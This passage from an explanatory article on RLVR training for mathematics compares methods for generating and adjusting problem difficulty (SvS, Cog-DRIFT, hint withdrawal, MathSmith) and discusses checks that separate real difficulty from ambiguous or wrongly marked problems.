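| Ordinary RLVR, extended to match the amount of data in SvS | 24.6 | 46.3 |
| Extra rollouts on the original hard problems | 21.7 | 50.9 |
| SvS with variations on easier problems | 22.8 | 42.8 |
| SvS with variations on hard problems | 27.9 | 53.1 |

On AIME 2025, pass@32 rose from 42.4% with ordinary RLVR to 65.2% with SvS. Extra rollouts on the original hard problems account for much of the average gain in pass@32 but did not improve pass@1. SvS did slightly worse than ordinary RLVR on both parts of OlymMATH, where pass@32 fell from 47.1% to 43.4% on the easier part and from 18.3% to 16.7% on the harder one.

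The fourth row supports the warning about easy problems. That run used the same generator but started from problems the model solved 37.5% to 75% of the time, and its pass@32 was slightly lower than with no generated problems. This drop below ordinary RLVR is small, and Liang and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its AIME scores, so the gap between the two SvS rows is better evidence.

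Variations can also amplify the quirks of the original problems. Every answer in DAPO-Math-17K is a whole number, and the variations keep those answers. The SvS model scored 75.6% on MATH-500, where many answers take other forms, compared with 87.0% for ordinary RLVR. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answers raised the SvS model's score to 88.6%.

### Making unsolved problems easier

A developer can also start with problems that are too hard for the model and make them easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) did this with mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. In one, the model must find how many cells of a 9 × 9 board can be cut along both diagonals without the board falling apart. An easier version gives the correct answer, 21, as an option alongside 15, 18 and 24. Other versions give ten options or reveal some digits of the answer.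 Each problem starts with four options and moves to the next harder format when the model gets at least half of its attempts right, ending with the original question.

The model got 33.8% of the four-option questions right. If it guesses at random whenever it can't solve a question, it solves only about 12% of them, and about two thirds of its correct answers are guesses. The early rewards therefore reinforce a lot of guessing. The later formats limit this because guesses rarely succeed on them.

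Cog-DRIFT raised accuracy on problems that Qwen had never solved from zero to 10.1% for Qwen and 8.6% for a Llama model with three billion parameters. Ordinary GRPO on the original questions reached 6.4% for Qwen and left Llama at zero. Qwen's improvement with GRPO suggests that it could already solve some of these problems occasionally, since 64 failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate of up to about 4.6%. Across six benchmarks, Cog-DRIFT raised Qwen's average from 35.9% to 40.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 33.9%. The evidence that Cog-DRIFT extends the range of problems Qwen can solve is weaker, because its gain in pass@128 on each AIME test was one question out of 30.

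Hints are another way to adjust difficulty. *POPE* used the opening section of a solution as a hint, but that section may end before the step the model can't find. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model split each solution into steps, which serve as hints, and score them by how original, difficult and important they were. The hardest problems start with the most hints, and the easiest have none. After a set number of appearances, a problem loses its least valuable hint, and this repeats until the model has to solve it without any.

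They compared several kinds of hints by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, where the model received no hints:

| Hints during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 55.5% |
| First half of the solution | 56.5% |
| Random steps | 58.7% |
| First quarter of the solution | 60.4% |
| Most valuable steps, never withdrawn | 60.8% |
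| Most valuable steps, gradually withdrawn | 62.6% |

Revealing half the solution was almost useless, probably because it left too little for the model to work out. Revealing the most valuable steps worked better than revealing random ones. This method needs a full worked solution, but many generated problems come with only a final answer.

### Long reasoning as a sign of difficulty

Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *MathSmith*, reward a problem writer for long solutions instead of a target pass rate. The writer, an eight-billion-parameter model, builds problems from concepts drawn at random from an online mathematics encyclopedia. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answers each problem five times. Apart from points for format, the reward is

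$$0.7\times\frac{\text{average length}}{\text{maximum length}}+0.3\times\text{agreement},$$

where agreement is 1 if more than half the answers match and 0 otherwise.

A problem scores 0.65 if its solutions are half the maximum length and their answers match, but 0.70 if the solver runs to the length limit every time and never gives the same answer twice. The formula can therefore rank a hopeless problem above a sound one.

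Solutions to the trained writer's problems averaged more than 26,000 tokens, compared with about 17,500 for AIME 2024. But routine work can also make solutions long. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with much larger numbers, and its solutions were more than three times as long as those for GSM8K.

With only the length reward, 84.9% of the problems were correctly formatted and had a valid answer from the solver. Adding the agreement reward raised this to 95.4%, but models trained on either set averaged 36.6% on hard benchmarks. Zhan and colleagues tested the problems with supervised fine-tuning, where a long solution gives the model more to imitate. In RLVR, problems with long solutions would make every rollout use a lot of compute, and a model with a tight token limit would often fail because it ran out of tokens.

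### Real and false difficulty

A low pass rate means only that the model rarely gives the reference answer. There are at least four possible reasons, and a problem of each kind can have a pass rate of 0.25:

- **Depth:** the solution needs an idea that the model finds in one attempt out of four.
- **Length:** the solution takes 27 routine steps, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time.
- **Ambiguity:** the question has four equally natural readings, and the reference answer fits only one.
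- **Wrong marking:** the reference answer is a mistake that the model makes a quarter of the time.

A generator that targets this pass rate rewards all four equally. Long problems can still be useful, since practice can make each step more reliable. An ambiguous problem mostly teaches the model to guess what the writer meant, and a wrongly marked one teaches it a mistake. R-Zero's reward is especially likely to favor ambiguous problems, because a question with two equally popular readings produces about 50% agreement and earns the maximum for difficulty.

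False difficulty also builds up at the hard end of a problem set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated problems have wrong reference answers that the model almost never gives, and the other 950 are spread evenly over pass rates. Wrong answers affect 5% of the set, but about a third of the problems with pass rates below 0.1, where there are about 95 sound problems and 50 wrong ones.

*Cog-DRIFT* gives a real example, although its problems came from an existing collection rather than a generator. Of the 8,922 problems that Qwen had never solved, GPT-5.4 judged only 5,922 complete and answerable. When Chen and colleagues also required the reference answer to match GPT-5.4's majority answer from three attempts, 958 remained. The stricter check probably removed some sound problems that GPT-5.4 got wrong. Even so, Llama scored 32.2% on MATH-500 after training on the 958 problems and 24.2% after training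 on all 8,922, while Qwen's score barely changed.

Several checks can help separate the causes, but most of them also change the mix of difficulties:

| Check | What it can detect | Effect on the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the answer with a program | Wrong reference answers | Restricts the set to problems that a program can answer |
| Compare with a stronger model's answers | Wrong answers and missing information | Removes many of the hardest problems, including sound ones that the stronger model can't solve |
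| Require several answers to agree | Ambiguity | Removes sound problems that the solver rarely gets right |
| Test again with a calculator or a higher token limit | Difficulty due to length | Moves long but routine problems into easier groups |
| Test again with one key step supplied | Difficulty due to a missing idea | Removes nothing, but identifies problems worth keeping |

Running a program to get the answer prevents calculation errors, but the problem can still be ambiguous. In Absolute Zero's function-writing tasks, the solver receives some inputs and outputs and a description of the function. Infinitely many functions fit any set of examples, and the system doesn't constrain the description, so a vague one can lower the pass rate and raise the writer's reward. The system also runs each program twice to reject those with random results, but a program that returns "True" or "False" at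 random passes this test half the time.

Agreement filters discard many of the problems a developer most wants. In R-Zero, a sound question that the Solver gets right 20% of the time, with its wrong answers scattered, has about a one in three chance of passing the filter. If the Solver gets it right 50% of the time, the chance is 89%.

If a stronger model reliably reaches the reference answer to a problem that the model being trained rarely solves, the problem is unlikely to be broken. If both models fail, the problem could be either broken or too hard for them, so this check works best when the model being trained is much weaker than the strongest one available.

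These checks would help most before the teacher receives the student's pass rate. In Sancaktar and colleagues' generator, a pass rate of zero leads to a request for an easier problem, which may not fix a broken one. Running the checks before the student starts would also avoid 32 attempts at a broken problem.

When deciding how many problems to generate, a developer has to allow for those that the checks discard. At the rates in *Cog-DRIFT*, a developer would need about 3,000 candidates to end up with 2,000 hard problems using only the completeness check, and about 18,600 using the answer check as well.
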